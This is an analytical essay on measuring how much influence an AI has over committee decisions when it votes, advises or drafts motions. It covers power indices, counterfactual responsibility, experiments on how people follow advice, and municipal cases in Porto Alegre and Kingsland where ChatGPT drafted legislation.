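The score is the probability that a member's vote becomes critical when winning votes are removed from the actual vote at random, one at a time, for as long as the result stays the same. In the seven-seat committee, this process stops at four yes votes, so a yes voter's score is the chance of being among the last four: 1 at 4–3, 4/5 at 5–2, 2/3 at 6–1 and 4/7 at 7–0. The degree of responsibility falls much faster, reaching 1/4 at 7–0.

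The random removals also solve the problem with the unanimous vote under [11; 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1]. The six-vote member has a veto and cannot be removed, so the first member removed is equally likely to be any of the other six. If it is the five-vote member, the AI's single vote becomes critical. If it is a one-vote member, the five-vote member becomes critical and the AI never does. So the AI's score is 1/6 and the five-vote member's is 5/6, whereas both had a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

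Averaged over all 128 patterns, the Recursive Measure of each seat in the seven-seat committee is 4/7, or 0.571. For any odd number n of equal members, it is (n + 1)/(2n), which stays above 1/2 however large the assembly becomes. This is hard to accept as a measure of power. In an assembly of 1,001 members, a single vote is critical about 2.5% of the time, but its Recursive Measure is still slightly more than 1/2. A member's chance of being on the winning side also approaches 1/2 as an assembly grows, so in a large body the measure mostly reflects that chance.

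Abizadeh and Vetta also test the Recursive Measure against conditions that they think any reasonable measure should meet. One is that a bloc should have at least as much power as its strongest member had alone. In *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (2022) they add five conditions about members with a veto. The Penrose-Banzhaf measure fails four of the five and the Shapley-Shubik index fails two, while the Recursive Measure meets them all. This counts in its favour, but less than it seems to, because they designed the measure and also chose the tests. They say that such conditions can only rule measures out, and that a measure also needs a convincing account of what it measures. In 2024 they published a later version that derives the measure from a set of axioms.

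### Does agreeing with the majority give a member power?

Abizadeh concludes from the measure that members of a permanent minority have less voting power than other people even when all votes have equal weight. Ingham and Kolodny dispute this in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?* (2023). They imagine 2,000,001 white voters who always vote for white supremacy and 1,000,000 black voters who always vote against it. They accept, for the sake of argument, that a superfluous vote on the winning side deserves partial credit.

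A white voter who votes yes joins 2,000,000 others on the winning side, and a black voter who voted yes would join 2,000,001, so the two would get almost the same credit. Neither would get any credit for voting no. The white voter counts as more powerful only if we assume that the other white voters would also have voted no if he had, because whatever changed his mind would have changed theirs.

Ingham and Kolodny think this is the wrong way to imagine a different vote. Their example is a man who prays for rain only on mornings when the forecast predicts it. It usually rains when he prays and stays dry when he doesn't, but he has no power over the weather. To find out what someone can do, one should change that person's action and keep everything before it the same.

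If we hold the other votes fixed and average each voter's efficacy over voting yes and voting no, a member of the usual minority can score higher than a member of the usual majority. Ingham and Kolodny describe five voters, one of whom, voter 1, usually stands alone against the other four. Suppose this happens in 80% of votes, and in the remaining 20% voters 2 and 3 side with voter 1 against voters 4 and 5. Voter 1 then scores 0.44 and voter 5 scores 0.375, because voter 1 is critical whenever the other four split evenly, as they do in that 20%.

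Their objection applies to an AI director. Suppose the six humans always vote yes. An AI that has learned to copy them gets an efficacy score of 4/7 in every vote, and an AI that always dissents gets 0. Neither can change any result, and the dissenter could get 4/7 by voting yes, so their scores differ because of how they vote, not what they are able to do. The objection does not affect the efficacy score as a measure of causal contribution after a vote, because the AI's actual vote is what matters then.

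### What a hundred votes reveal

A single vote says little about an AI's power. If its vote was critical, a 95% confidence interval for how often this happens runs from 2.5% to 100%. If it was not, the interval runs from 0% to 97.5%. A long record is much more informative. Here is an invented one for the seven-seat committee:

| Result | AI's vote | Number of votes | AI's vote critical? | Degree of responsibility | Efficacy score |
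|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 7–0 | Yes | 60 | No | 1/4 | 4/7 |
| Passes 6–1 | Yes | 15 | No | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Passes 5–2 | Yes | 8 | No | 1/2 | 4/5 |
| Passes 5–2 | No | 5 | No | 0 | 0 |
| Passes 4–3 | Yes | 9 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Fails 3–4 | No | 3 | Yes | 1 | 1 |

The AI's vote was critical 12 times. Had it voted the other way each time, nine motions that passed would have failed and three that failed would have passed. If all the members had voted by coin toss, the AI's vote would have been critical about 31 times in 100, and almost certainly more than 20 times. The seat's formal power is still 0.3125, but its vote is critical much less often on this board. The 95% confidence interval for the true frequency of critical votes is about 6% to 20%, if the motions are independent of one another.

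The AI's average degree of responsibility is 0.36, compared with 0.465 under coin tossing, and its average efficacy score is 0.63, compared with 0.57. Frequent agreement lowers average responsibility and raises average efficacy, so a company that reported only the Recursive Measure would conclude that its AI was unusually powerful, even though the AI's vote seldom mattered on that board.

The six humans voted yes 88% of the time. If their votes were independent, they would have split 3–3 on only two or three motions in 100 and all voted yes on about 46. They actually split 3–3 on 12 and all voted yes on 60. Their votes are therefore correlated, with many motions that everyone likes and a few that divide the board. If those few are the largest investments, the AI's 12 critical votes matter more than their number suggests, because the count treats all motions alike.

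The record from Samruk-Kazyna's board is shorter than this. SKAI had taken part in between 18 and 42 votes by January 2026, according to an official's rough figures. Even if none of its votes was critical, the true frequency of critical votes could still be as high as 15% with 18 votes or 7% with 42, at 95% confidence.

A longer record would narrow that range, but it would not show why the directors agreed. Counting 12 critical votes means assuming that the humans would have voted the same way whatever the AI did. If two of them had been following its recommendations, different recommendations would also have defeated the eight motions that passed 5–2 with support from the AI and both followers.

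## How much influence does an AI have if it only advises the voters?

An AI that advises without voting, as one does for the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates, scores 0 on every power index, because it can never turn a losing coalition into a winning one. Any influence it has comes through its advice, so the natural thing to measure is how far the advice changes the chance that a motion passes:

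effect of advice = P(motion passes if the AI advises yes) − P(motion passes if the AI advises no)

Both probabilities are for the same motion and the same members, and only the advice differs. A record of past meetings does not give them directly, because an AI that merely predicted how the members would vote anyway would seem to decide every motion.

Suppose all seven seats in the committee belong to humans, who would vote by coin toss if left alone, and each now votes as the AI advises with probability 0.6. If the AI advises yes, the chance of at least four yes votes is

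35(0.6)⁴(0.4)³ + 21(0.6)⁵(0.4)² + 7(0.6)⁶(0.4) + (0.6)⁷ = 0.710.

If the AI advises no, the motion passes with probability 0.290. The effect of the advice is therefore 0.42, more than the 0.3125 for a voting seat, even though each member votes against the AI's advice 40% of the time.

This is because small effects on seven votes add up. Machover (2007) points out in *Discussion topic* that an independent member's chance of being critical equals the rate at which the motion's chance of passing rises with that member's probability of voting yes. The advice moves this probability from 0.4 to 0.6 for each of seven members, which suggests an effect of about 7 × 0.2 × 0.3125 = 0.44. The exact figure is slightly lower because close votes become rarer as the members lean one way. An adviser has more influence than a voting member once each member sides with it more than about 57% of the time.

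If the AI holds one of the seven seats and sways the other six equally, the motion needs three human votes when the AI is in favour and four when it is against. The motion passes with probability 0.821 in the first case and 0.179 in the second, so the AI's effect is the difference, 0.64.

| Chance that each human votes as advised | AI advises seven humans | AI votes and advises six humans |
|---|---|---|
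| 0.5 | 0 | 0.313 |
| 0.6 | 0.420 | 0.642 |
| 0.7 | 0.748 | 0.859 |
| 0.8 | 0.933 | 0.966 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Advice has less effect on a board that approves nearly everything. Suppose each of the seven humans copies the AI on a fifth of motions, as in the example above, but otherwise votes yes 90% of the time. Motions then pass with probability 0.999 if the AI advises yes and 0.898 if it advises no, an effect of 0.10. But an AI with a vote and no influence on the other votes would be critical in only 1.5% of cases on such a board, so advice has a much bigger advantage over a vote there than on a divided board.

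### Followers and blocs

The AI's influence can also be concentrated in a few members. If two of the seven humans always vote as the AI advises and the other five toss coins, the motion needs at least two of those five votes when the AI advises yes and at least four when it advises no. The effect of the advice on the probability that the motion passes is therefore 26/32 − 6/32 = 0.625.

| Followers among seven humans | Effect of advice | Chance that another member's vote is critical |
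|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3125 | 0.3125 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |

One follower in effect gives the AI a seat. Four give it the whole committee, and the other three members might as well stay at home. (The last column assumes that the AI is equally likely to advise yes or no.)

The followers need not have agreed to vote together, or even know about one another. If three directors each put the board papers into the same chatbot the night before and vote as it suggests, they form a bloc, and the chatbot has an effect of 0.875 on a board that never appointed an AI adviser. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) makes a similar point about forecasting, describing AI as a single source that many people consult privately. This influence is harder to see than persuasion among colleagues in a meeting, because each director consults the chatbot alone and the secretary records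 three separate votes.

The bloc may be hard to detect from the votes alone. In *Bridging Dependence*, Karge (2026) studies an "opinion leader" who does not vote but whom each voter copies with probability π. If the leader and the voters are equally likely to choose a given option, the correlation between any two voters is π². The probability is squared because the leader links two votes only when both voters copy on the same occasion. In the example with an effect of 0.42, each member copies the AI with probability 0.2 and otherwise tosses a coin, so the correlation is 0.04. Any two members would then agree on 52% of motions instead of 50%, a difference that would take a very long voting record to detect.

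Consulting different models does not guarantee independent advice either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a legal question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 was right. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) found that in all-AI committees, a mathematical model with correlated errors fitted the results better than one assuming independence (an R² of 0.967 against 0.840). In the paper's theoretical model, shared errors also prevent a majority vote's error rate from falling to zero, however many members are added.

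Those are errors on questions with a right answer. Investment advice may vary more. In the pension savings experiment in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), two leading models, given the same information, gave substantively different recommendations. A board whose members use different models is probably somewhere between a bloc and a set of independent voters, and only a test on the kind of motion it votes on could show where.

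### Influence through other voters

An AI with a vote can influence the result through the members who copy it, but the Penrose-Banzhaf measure leaves this out. Calculating the chance of a critical vote from realistic probabilities does not fix this. In George Wilmers's example, five members never split 3–2, so nobody's vote is ever critical, even if one member leads all the others.

In *Measuring Influence for Dependent Voters* (2008), the philosophers Bovens and Beisbart therefore add information about who influences whom. They draw a probabilistic causal network, a structural model whose arrows carry probabilities. An arrow from one vote to another means that the second depends on the first. Shared causes, such as political views that several members hold, have their own variables.

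To measure a member's influence when that member votes no, they proceed as follows:

1. Infer from the no vote how the others probably voted.
2. Switch the vote to yes. Keep everything that the vote does not influence as it was, and recalculate the votes that it does influence.
3. Subtract the original chance of passing from the new one.

They do the same in reverse for a yes vote and average the two differences, weighted by how often the member votes each way:

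Dᵢ = P(i votes no) × [Q₀ − P(pass | i votes no)] + P(i votes yes) × [P(pass | i votes yes) − Q₁]

Q₀ is the probability that the motion would have passed if a member who voted no had voted yes, and Q₁ is the probability that it would have passed if a member who voted yes had voted no. Epidemiologists use the same calculation, called the average treatment effect, to estimate how much a treatment improves survival when some patients chose it and others did not.

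The main example is a court of three justices, Scalia, Thomas and Ginsburg, who decide by majority. Each votes yes half the time. Thomas watches Scalia and votes the same way with probability 0.9, while Ginsburg votes independently. If Scalia votes no, the motion passes only if both of the others support it, which has probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If he had voted yes, Thomas would probably have followed him, and the chance of passing would have been 0.95. Scalia's influence is the difference, 0.9. If Thomas had switched from no to yes, Scalia's vote would not have changed, so the chance of passing would have risen only from 0.05 to 0.55, and Thomas's influence is 0.5.

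Now suppose that Thomas and Scalia agree 90% of the time because they share political views, not because Thomas follows Scalia. Every voting pattern is exactly as likely as before.

| Justice | Thomas follows Scalia | Scalia and Thomas share views | Penrose-Banzhaf measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalia | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Thomas | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ginsburg | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

An AI director in Scalia's position would have an influence of 0.9 if its colleague had read its opinion, but 0.5 if the two had merely learned from the same cases. It would be impossible to tell which had happened from the recorded votes alone, however many there were.

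The measure equals Banzhaf's when all votes are independent and equally likely to be yes or no. Otherwise the two differ, because this measure uses realistic probabilities and allows one vote to affect others. Influence can also be negative. If Thomas and Ginsburg always vote against Scalia, his influence is −1, because his support defeats a motion. Theirs is 1 each, since either could change the result by voting with him. An AI that the directors distrust could have negative influence in the same way.

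In a version of Wilmers's example, Bovens and Beisbart let each of the five members influence everyone who votes later. Influence then falls from 2/3 for the first voter to 0 for the last, although nobody's vote is ever critical on its own. Bovens and Beisbart later published the measure in *Measuring voting power for dependent voters through causal models* (2011).

For an adviser, one can add the advice to the network as a variable with arrows to the votes. If nothing that affects the advice also affects the votes by another route, the measure reduces to the difference between a motion's probability of passing when the AI supports it and when the AI opposes it. That condition rarely holds, because the AI and the voters read the same proposal and both favor good ones. Comparing the motions the AI supported with those it opposed would therefore overstate its influence.

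One objection is that this no longer measures voting power, which is supposed to depend only on the vote and the rule. Bovens and Beisbart reply that casting a vote, or letting colleagues know how one intends to vote, can sway other people, and that a measure of political influence ought to include this. Their reply is persuasive for a company that wants to know what its present AI does, but less so for one that is choosing a voting rule. Beisbart also proposes an alternative based on groups of voters, partly because information about causes is often very hard to get.

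### Was the advice decisive in a particular vote?

The same reasoning works after a vote. Suppose the AI advised yes and seven human members then passed the motion 7–0. In the structural model, the advice is a = 1, each follower's vote is vᵢ = a, and the vote of each member who would have voted yes regardless is vᵢ = 1. Changing a to 0 changes every follower's vote to no. With four or more followers, at most three yes votes remain and the motion fails, so the advice has a degree of responsibility of 1.

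With two followers, five yes votes remain. Two of the other members would also have to switch before the advice became critical, so its degree of responsibility is 1/3.

| Followers | Yes votes left if the AI had advised no | Other changes needed (k) | Degree of responsibility of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 3 or fewer | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 1/4 |
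| 0 | 7 | – | 0 |

A high figure for the advice takes nothing away from the humans. Each member's vote still has a degree of at least 1/4.

Everything in the table depends on what each member would have done if the AI had not given its advice, which could mean that it kept silent or that it objected. Suppose four directors would have voted yes if the AI had kept silent but no if it had objected. Its advice then made a difference only in comparison with an objection. Chockler and Halpern's definition needs only one alternative that would have changed the result, so the AI's degree of responsibility is 1 if the model allows it to object. A company that suspects its AI of talking the board into a bad investment should make silence the only alternative in the model. If the complaint is that the AI failed to stop the investment, an objection is the right comparison.

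*How to make a difference* (Beisbart and Bovens 2009, a workshop draft) deals with the case where nobody knows who the followers were. In its example, three people vote no, and one of them, A, may have influenced another, B. B might copy A (probability 0.2), do the opposite (0.15), always vote yes (0.25) or always vote no (0.4). Since both voted no, B must have been copying or must always vote no. The probability that B was copying is therefore 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4) = 1/3. This is also the best estimate of A's power on that occasion, because if A had switched, the result would have changed only if B had switched too.

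The committee whose members copy the AI with probability 0.2 gives the same fraction. After advice to vote yes, a yes vote came from a copier with probability 0.2/0.6 = 1/3. The chance that enough of the yes voters were copying is therefore:

| Result after the AI advises yes | Probability of this result | Copiers needed for the advice to be decisive | Chance that there were enough |
|---|---|---|---|
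| Passes 4–3 | 0.290 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Passes 5–2 | 0.261 | 2 | 0.54 |
| Passes 6–1 | 0.131 | 3 | 0.32 |
| Passes 7–0 | 0.028 | 4 | 0.17 |

Multiplying the second column by the fourth and adding up the rows gives 0.42, the effect of the advice as measured before the vote. Once the result is known, the advice is most likely to have changed it if the vote was close. It probably did not change a unanimous result, though this would be different for a committee whose members follow the advice more often.

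Even a complete record of the advice and the votes does not determine how much influence the AI had. If each member copied the AI with probability 0.6 and did the opposite with probability 0.4, the votes would look the same as before, but a 7–0 result in line with the advice would mean that all seven had copied it, so the advice was certainly decisive. Directors are unlikely to behave this way, but the example shows that the 17% depends on an assumption about how people respond to advice. Beisbart and Bovens make this point with their own example, in which the leader's average power before the vote is 0.9 under either mechanism.

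### How far do people follow advice?

These formulas require the probability that a member votes yes after each kind of advice. The experiment closest to the seven-seat committee is Kawamura and Vlaseros (2015), *Expert Information and Majority Decisions*, which used a shared "expert" signal rather than an AI. Committees of seven or fifteen people guessed by majority vote which of two boxes held a prize. Each member received a private signal that was right 65% of the time, and everyone saw the expert signal, which was right 70% of the time. Members knew both percentages, played 60 rounds, and could not talk.

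Members of seven-person committees voted with the expert 65% of the time when the two signals disagreed and 95% of the time when the signals agreed. The majority voted with the expert in 97.8% of 360 decisions, and in every decision by the larger committees.

These rates can go into the formula. If the right answer is yes and the expert signal is yes, a member votes yes with probability 0.65 × 0.95 + 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.845. If the signal is no instead, the probability is 0.65 × 0.35 + 0.35 × 0.05 = 0.245. A committee of seven such members chooses yes with probability 0.986 in the first case and 0.066 in the second, so the expert's effect is the difference, 0.92. The calculation also predicts that 97.1% of decisions match the expert, which is close to the observed rate.

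The match rate alone would have been misleading, because committees that ignored the expert and voted on their private signals would still have matched it about 62% of the time. Members also differed widely, which the averages don't show. In seven-person committees, about a quarter of the members, or nearly two per committee, almost always sided with the expert when it contradicted their own signal. Two members who always followed the expert would give it an effect of 0.625 if the other five tossed coins.

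Following the expert made large committees less accurate. Committees of fifteen were right 82.8% of the time without the expert and 67.8% with it, because members ignored their fifteen pieces of private information and followed one that was slightly better. Kawamura and Vlaseros suggest letting only some members hear the expert. A board could do the same with an AI. If only two of seven directors received its advice and did not pass it on, its effect could not exceed 0.625 when the other five voted by coin toss.

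Recent experiments with real AI systems suggest that groups can be more selective. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered quiz questions with advice from two AIs. Teams that began with a wrong answer switched to correct AI advice 68% of the time on average, and 82% of the time when both AIs gave it. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams gave up a correct answer only a little over 10% of the time. But if one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team rejected the other's correct advice in 64.5% of cases. The teams gave joint answers, so these figures describe the effect on a group's decision and should not be used as probabilities for a single member. A single number also can't describe an AI's effect, which depended on whether the AI was right and whether the other AI agreed with it.

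An AI's influence also depends on when it gives its advice. INSEAD, the business school, describes two studies of teams that received algorithmic advice on a prediction task. Teams adopted the advice more readily when it came early, and then put less effort into making sense of the problem together. Early advice improved their predictions in the first study, but in the second it hurt performance when the algorithm was poor. A board that circulates an AI's conclusion with the meeting papers should therefore expect more members to follow it than if they heard it after the discussion.

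An AI can also change minds without favouring a side. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) tested a system that prompts people to reflect on their views about a policy in connection with a group discussion. Of those who used it, 13.8% changed their stance (for, neutral or against), compared with 7.4% and 6.4% in two comparison groups. The direction of change did not differ between the groups. The system would look influential if measured by how many people changed their minds, but these figures don't suggest that it made either result more likely.

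Experiments on individuals give widely varying estimates of an AI adviser's influence. In the pension experiment, 400 South Korean employees chose a portfolio and then received either an aggressive or a cautious recommendation from an AI. Of these, 81% revised their choice, and 95% of those who revised moved towards the advice, or 77% of all participants. Yet most combined the advice with their own judgement instead of adopting it. A director who moves halfway towards the AI's view may still vote the same way, so 77% is too high an estimate of the share of directors who would follow the AI.

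*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found no effect on behaviour. Some of its 572 participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity after talking to ChatGPT, to another person or to nobody, and neither kind of conversation changed how much they gave. People may well hold firmer views about their own generosity than about a portfolio, and a director's vote on a routine contract is probably more like the portfolio.

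Studies of AI advice need a control group that gets no advice, because some answers would have been wrong anyway. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) asked tutors and online participants to judge tutoring decisions with an AI's suggestions. When the AI showed only its answer and that answer was wrong, 66% of the tutors' answers and 75.5% of the online participants' answers were also wrong. People who saw no suggestions made significantly fewer errors on the same questions, and only the difference between the groups measures the AI's influence.

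None of these experiments involved directors voting on real motions, so a company cannot take its probabilities from them. The closest match, which found an effect of 0.92, used strangers who could not speak to one another and had little other information. A company could run its own test more easily than a court could. Bovens and Beisbart suggest testing whether Thomas follows Scalia by switching Scalia's vote, which no court would permit. A board, however, can have its AI write a recommendation on every motion and keep a randomly chosen half of them sealed until after the vote. If members agree more often with the recommendations they have read than with the sealed ones, the difference is due to the advice.

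In the committee where the advice has an effect of 0.42, members would agree with 60% of the recommendations they read and 50% of the sealed ones. With seven members, it would take about 54 motions for the margin of error to shrink to that 10-point gap, and more if votes on the same motion are correlated. By an official's rough count, SKAI's board had not yet reached 54 motions in January 2026.

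## How much influence does an AI have if it drafts what is voted on?

Whoever drafts a motion can choose the version they prefer from all those the members would accept. Power indices don't measure this influence because they take the motion as given, so a drafter or adviser without a vote scores 0 on all of them.

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how much a drafter can gain. In their model, one person or group, the agenda setter, has the sole right to make a proposal. The voters can only accept or reject it, and if they reject it, the status quo continues.

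### Take it or leave it

Suppose humans hold all seven seats on the committee and vote on a yearly budget, currently $2 million. Their ideal budgets are 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 million. Each member votes yes if the proposed budget is at least as close to their ideal as the current one. The median member, who wants $5 million, therefore accepts anything from $2 million to $8 million.

An AI drafts the proposal and aims for 8. The members who want 5, 6, 7 and 8 vote yes, and the proposal passes 4–3. The AI gets what it aimed for even though it has no vote and five of the seven members would have preferred 5 over 8. If a rival could have proposed 5, that amount would have won, because a majority prefers it to any other amount.

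The drafter's gain depends on what happens if the members say no:

| Status quo | What the median member accepts | Result if the drafter wants 8 | Result if the drafter wants as much as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 10 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 to 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 to 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | only 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 to 6 | 6 | 6 |

Once the status quo reaches 5, the drafter can gain nothing, since no majority wants to spend more. Below 5, a lower status quo lets the drafter pass a larger budget. Romer and Rosenthal conclude that voters can be better off if the drafter may spend some money without their approval. If the budget is 4 whenever voters reject a proposal, the drafter can get only 6, but if it is 2, the drafter can get 8.

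Oregon's school districts later provided a test. Until 1987, if voters rejected a district's proposed levy, the fallback was often little or no levy money. From 1987 to 1990, the district could still spend at least as much as the year before. *The twilight of the setter* (Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal) found that this guarantee sharply limited districts' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

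Amendments also weaken the drafter. Suppose the member who wants 6 may propose that amount as an amendment to the AI's 8. The amendment passes because five members prefer 6 to 8 and one is indifferent, and the amended budget then beats the status quo of 2. If every member may propose amendments until no further amendment would pass, the result is 5, and the drafter has no influence on it.

A drafter who can make repeated proposals may be much stronger. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a setter who adapts each new proposal to the policy the last vote left in place. The setter gets its favourite outcome from any starting point, even when the voters anticipate its later proposals. This requires a policy with enough dimensions, such as a division of money among many people. It does not work on the single scale above, where no proposal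 can beat 5, but a real ordinance sets fees, distances and deadlines at once.

The 1978 model also assumes that the setter knows exactly what the voters will accept. An AI with access to a board's past decisions, such as SKAI, could estimate this, though probably not to the exact dollar. Rosenthal himself later wrote in *The Setter Model* (2012) that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics.

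### Measuring drafters and voters on one scale

The economists Stefan Napel and Mika Widgrén proposed a measure that covers both roles. In *Strategic Power Revisited* (Napel and Widgrén 2002), a player's power is the difference between the actual outcome and a "shadow outcome", the one that would have followed if the player had acted differently or wanted something different. For a small change in what the player wants, this gives:

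power of player i = ∂x\*/∂λᵢ

Here λᵢ is the result player i likes best, and x\* is the outcome when all players pursue their own preferences under the given procedure. A power of 1 means that when λᵢ shifts, the outcome shifts by the same amount.

In the budget example with a status quo of 2, a drafter who wants 7 gets 7, and one who wants 7.1 gets 7.1, so the drafter's power is 1 and the median member's is 0. A drafter who wants 9 or 9.1 can get only 8, so the drafter's power is 0. But if the median member's ideal rose from 5 to 5.1, the drafter could raise the proposal from 8 to 8.2, so the median member's power is 2. If members can amend freely, the outcome depends only on the median member's ideal, and the median member's power is 1.

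These figures describe one situation. Napel and Widgrén calculate power in advance by averaging over the situations that might arise. If the drafter's ideal is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, the drafter's average power is 0.6 and the median member's is 0.4. With a status quo of 4 instead, the drafter's is 0.2 and the median member's is 0.8. The other six members have 0 in both cases, but only because the example fixes who the median member is.

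The Penrose-Banzhaf measure is a special case. Suppose an official always puts a fixed motion to the committee and the seven members vote by coin toss. Each member's vote then has the usual average effect of 0.3125. The official's average effect is 0.5, because withholding the motion would change the result whenever it was going to pass. An official who can withhold a motion but not change its text therefore has more influence than a voting member.

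Napel and Widgrén distinguish power from getting what one wants. Luxembourg's vote never affected the outcome in the early Council of Ministers, but its views were so close to those of Belgium and the Netherlands that it was often satisfied with the result. An earlier index based on satisfaction would have rated it as powerful. The same index would overrate the power of an AI that drafts only what its user already wanted.

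### Should preferences count?

Matthew Braham and Manfred Holler objected in 2005 that power is a general ability, which a player has under the rules regardless of what anyone wants. They compared it to solubility, which a substance has whether or not anyone puts it in water. On this view, a measure that changes with the members' preferences doesn't describe the rule alone.

In *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, Napel and Widgrén (2005) reply that some salts are more soluble than others, so measuring an ability requires more than showing that it exists. They also argue that other people's preferences determine what a player can do. A drafter can propose a budget of 9 but cannot get it passed if a majority prefers the status quo. Braham and Holler would count a phobia, but not a strong dislike, as a limit on someone's options. Napel and Widgrén see no clear line between the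 two.

Their reply works well for drafters, because how much a drafter can get past the voters depends on more than the rule. It is less helpful to someone designing a board whose future members are unknown. The designer can average over possible preferences to avoid relying on any particular person's wishes, but the result then depends on which preferences and which status quo the designer considers likely. In the example, moving the status quo from 2 to 4 cut the drafter's power by two thirds, though the rule stayed the same. Napel and Widgrén accept that measures that ignore preferences are better for some questions, such as which voting weights would be fair.

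An AI may have no stable preferences to vary, but the framework also allows varying a player's action. For a drafter, this means replacing the draft and working out what the committee would have adopted. The degree of responsibility requires the same comparison.

### Responsibility for a text

Suppose the committee passes an AI's draft 7–0. The structural model must include a variable for the text as well as the seven votes. If the outcome is "the committee adopted this text", a different draft would have been enough to prevent it, so the draft has a degree of responsibility of 1, compared with 1/4 for each vote.

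When the outcome is "the committee adopted some rule on the subject", the draft's degree is 0 if all seven members would have voted for the alternative draft too, because no change to their votes would then make the choice of draft critical. If two of them would have rejected the alternative, it would still have passed 5–2. Two more votes would have to change before the choice mattered, so the draft's degree is 1/3. If the alternative was no draft at all, there would have been nothing to vote on, and the degree is 1 again. Each vote's degree is still 1/4 in all three cases.

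A law in Porto Alegre, in southern Brazil, shows how much the description matters. In June 2023 the councillor Ramiro Rosário asked ChatGPT for a bill to stop the water department from charging property owners to replace stolen meters. ChatGPT's bill had eight articles and included an idea that was not in the prompt. If the department took more than 30 days to replace a meter, the owner would not have to pay water bills for the period without one. Rosário liked this and kept it, according to Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024). The council passed the bill unanimously on 18 October, and Rosário revealed its origin only after the mayor had signed it.

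There is even some evidence of what else ChatGPT might have drafted. Journalists at the newspaper Folha entered the same prompt and received a similar bill without the deadline or the waiver, as Gazeta's *Lei redigida por ChatGPT é aprovada por unanimidade em Porto Alegre* reports. If the council would have passed that version too, and nobody would have added the missing parts, the degrees are:

| Outcome | With Folha's draft instead | Degree of the original draft |
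|---|---|---|
| The city stops charging for stolen meters | Still happens | 0 |
| The city waives water bills after 30 days | Does not happen | 1 |

One rerun is weak evidence, since the same prompt can produce a different text each time. A council that saved its prompts could run each one 20 times and count how often a clause appeared. The comparison also changes if Rosário would otherwise have worked without AI. He said that councillors commonly copy a similar law from another city. If he had done that, whether the waiver appeared would have depended on which city he chose.

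Rosário's decision to keep the waiver also has a degree of 1, because he could have deleted it. If all 36 councillors voted yes and the bill needed 19 votes, each vote had a degree of 1/18. Rosário also chose the subject, which To Vima's *The City That's Trying to Replace Politicians With Computers* describes as "purposefully boring", and he expected the bill to pass easily. In the setter model's terms, a human controlled the agenda and the AI filled in part of the proposal.

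### What did people change?

Rosário told the Associated Press, whose report The Independent carried, that he filed ChatGPT's bill unchanged. But the council did not vote on that text. A file from the Câmara de Vereadores de Porto Alegre, the city council, shows ChatGPT's version beside the one its drafting office produced. The office turned the eight articles into a single new article of a 1987 law, plus a clause on when it took effect. It deleted an article that let the water department issue further rules and replaced "owner" with "user of the service", which presumably brought in tenants.

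These edits left the deadline and the waiver in place. According to the file, the office did not change ChatGPT's written justification, but the bill itself, Rosário's *Projeto de Lei Complementar* (2023), has small changes there too, again from owners to users. The bill also keeps a grammatical slip from ChatGPT's last paragraph.

A larger and more recent case is Kingsland, a city of about 20,000 people in the US state of Georgia. Its city manager, Lee Spell, gave a journalist at Transformer 1,974 of his ChatGPT conversations. In October 2025 he wrote one sentence asking ChatGPT for an ordinance on water backflow. ChatGPT offered a fuller version, then a resolution setting fees, then a guide for staff, and Spell said yes each time. The exchange took three minutes, according to El País' *El pueblo de EEUU al que gobierna ChatGPT*. The council approved the package almost verbatim two weeks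 later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*.

Spell says that people review every ordinance, and the city's water superintendent said he had read this one. But the superintendent did not recognise its $50 inspection fee, and he called the $25 annual charge for registering a device a mistake because owners were supposed to pay it once. Compared with the text he would have written, ChatGPT's draft has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the charge being annual. Its degree of responsibility for Kingsland adopting a backflow ordinance at all is probably 0, since Spell had asked for one. The fee resolution is harder to judge because ChatGPT suggested writing it. If Spell would not have thought of it himself, ChatGPT put an item on the agenda as well as drafting it.

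The setter model assumes that voters can only accept or reject a proposal, which is not strictly true here because the council could have amended the package. But the right to amend limits a drafter only if members notice what they would want to change, and even the official in charge of water had overlooked a fee.

In December 2025 Spell gave ChatGPT another county's draft rules for data centres and asked it to rewrite them for Kingsland. The council passed the result 3–0 on 9 March 2026. Before the vote, one councillor said he did not know who had written it but that they had done a very good job. The noise limits and cooling rule came from the other county's draft. If Spell would otherwise have copied that draft by hand, ChatGPT's version has a degree of responsibility of 0 for both. The ordinance also referred to a "Heavy Industrial" district that Kingsland's code reportedly lacks, and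 it is unclear from the reports whether ChatGPT introduced that reference.

By early May, the city was considering suspending the ordinance for 90 days because "more work needs to be done", according to News4Jax's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026). The council later rescinded the ordinance after it emerged that there had been no public hearing.

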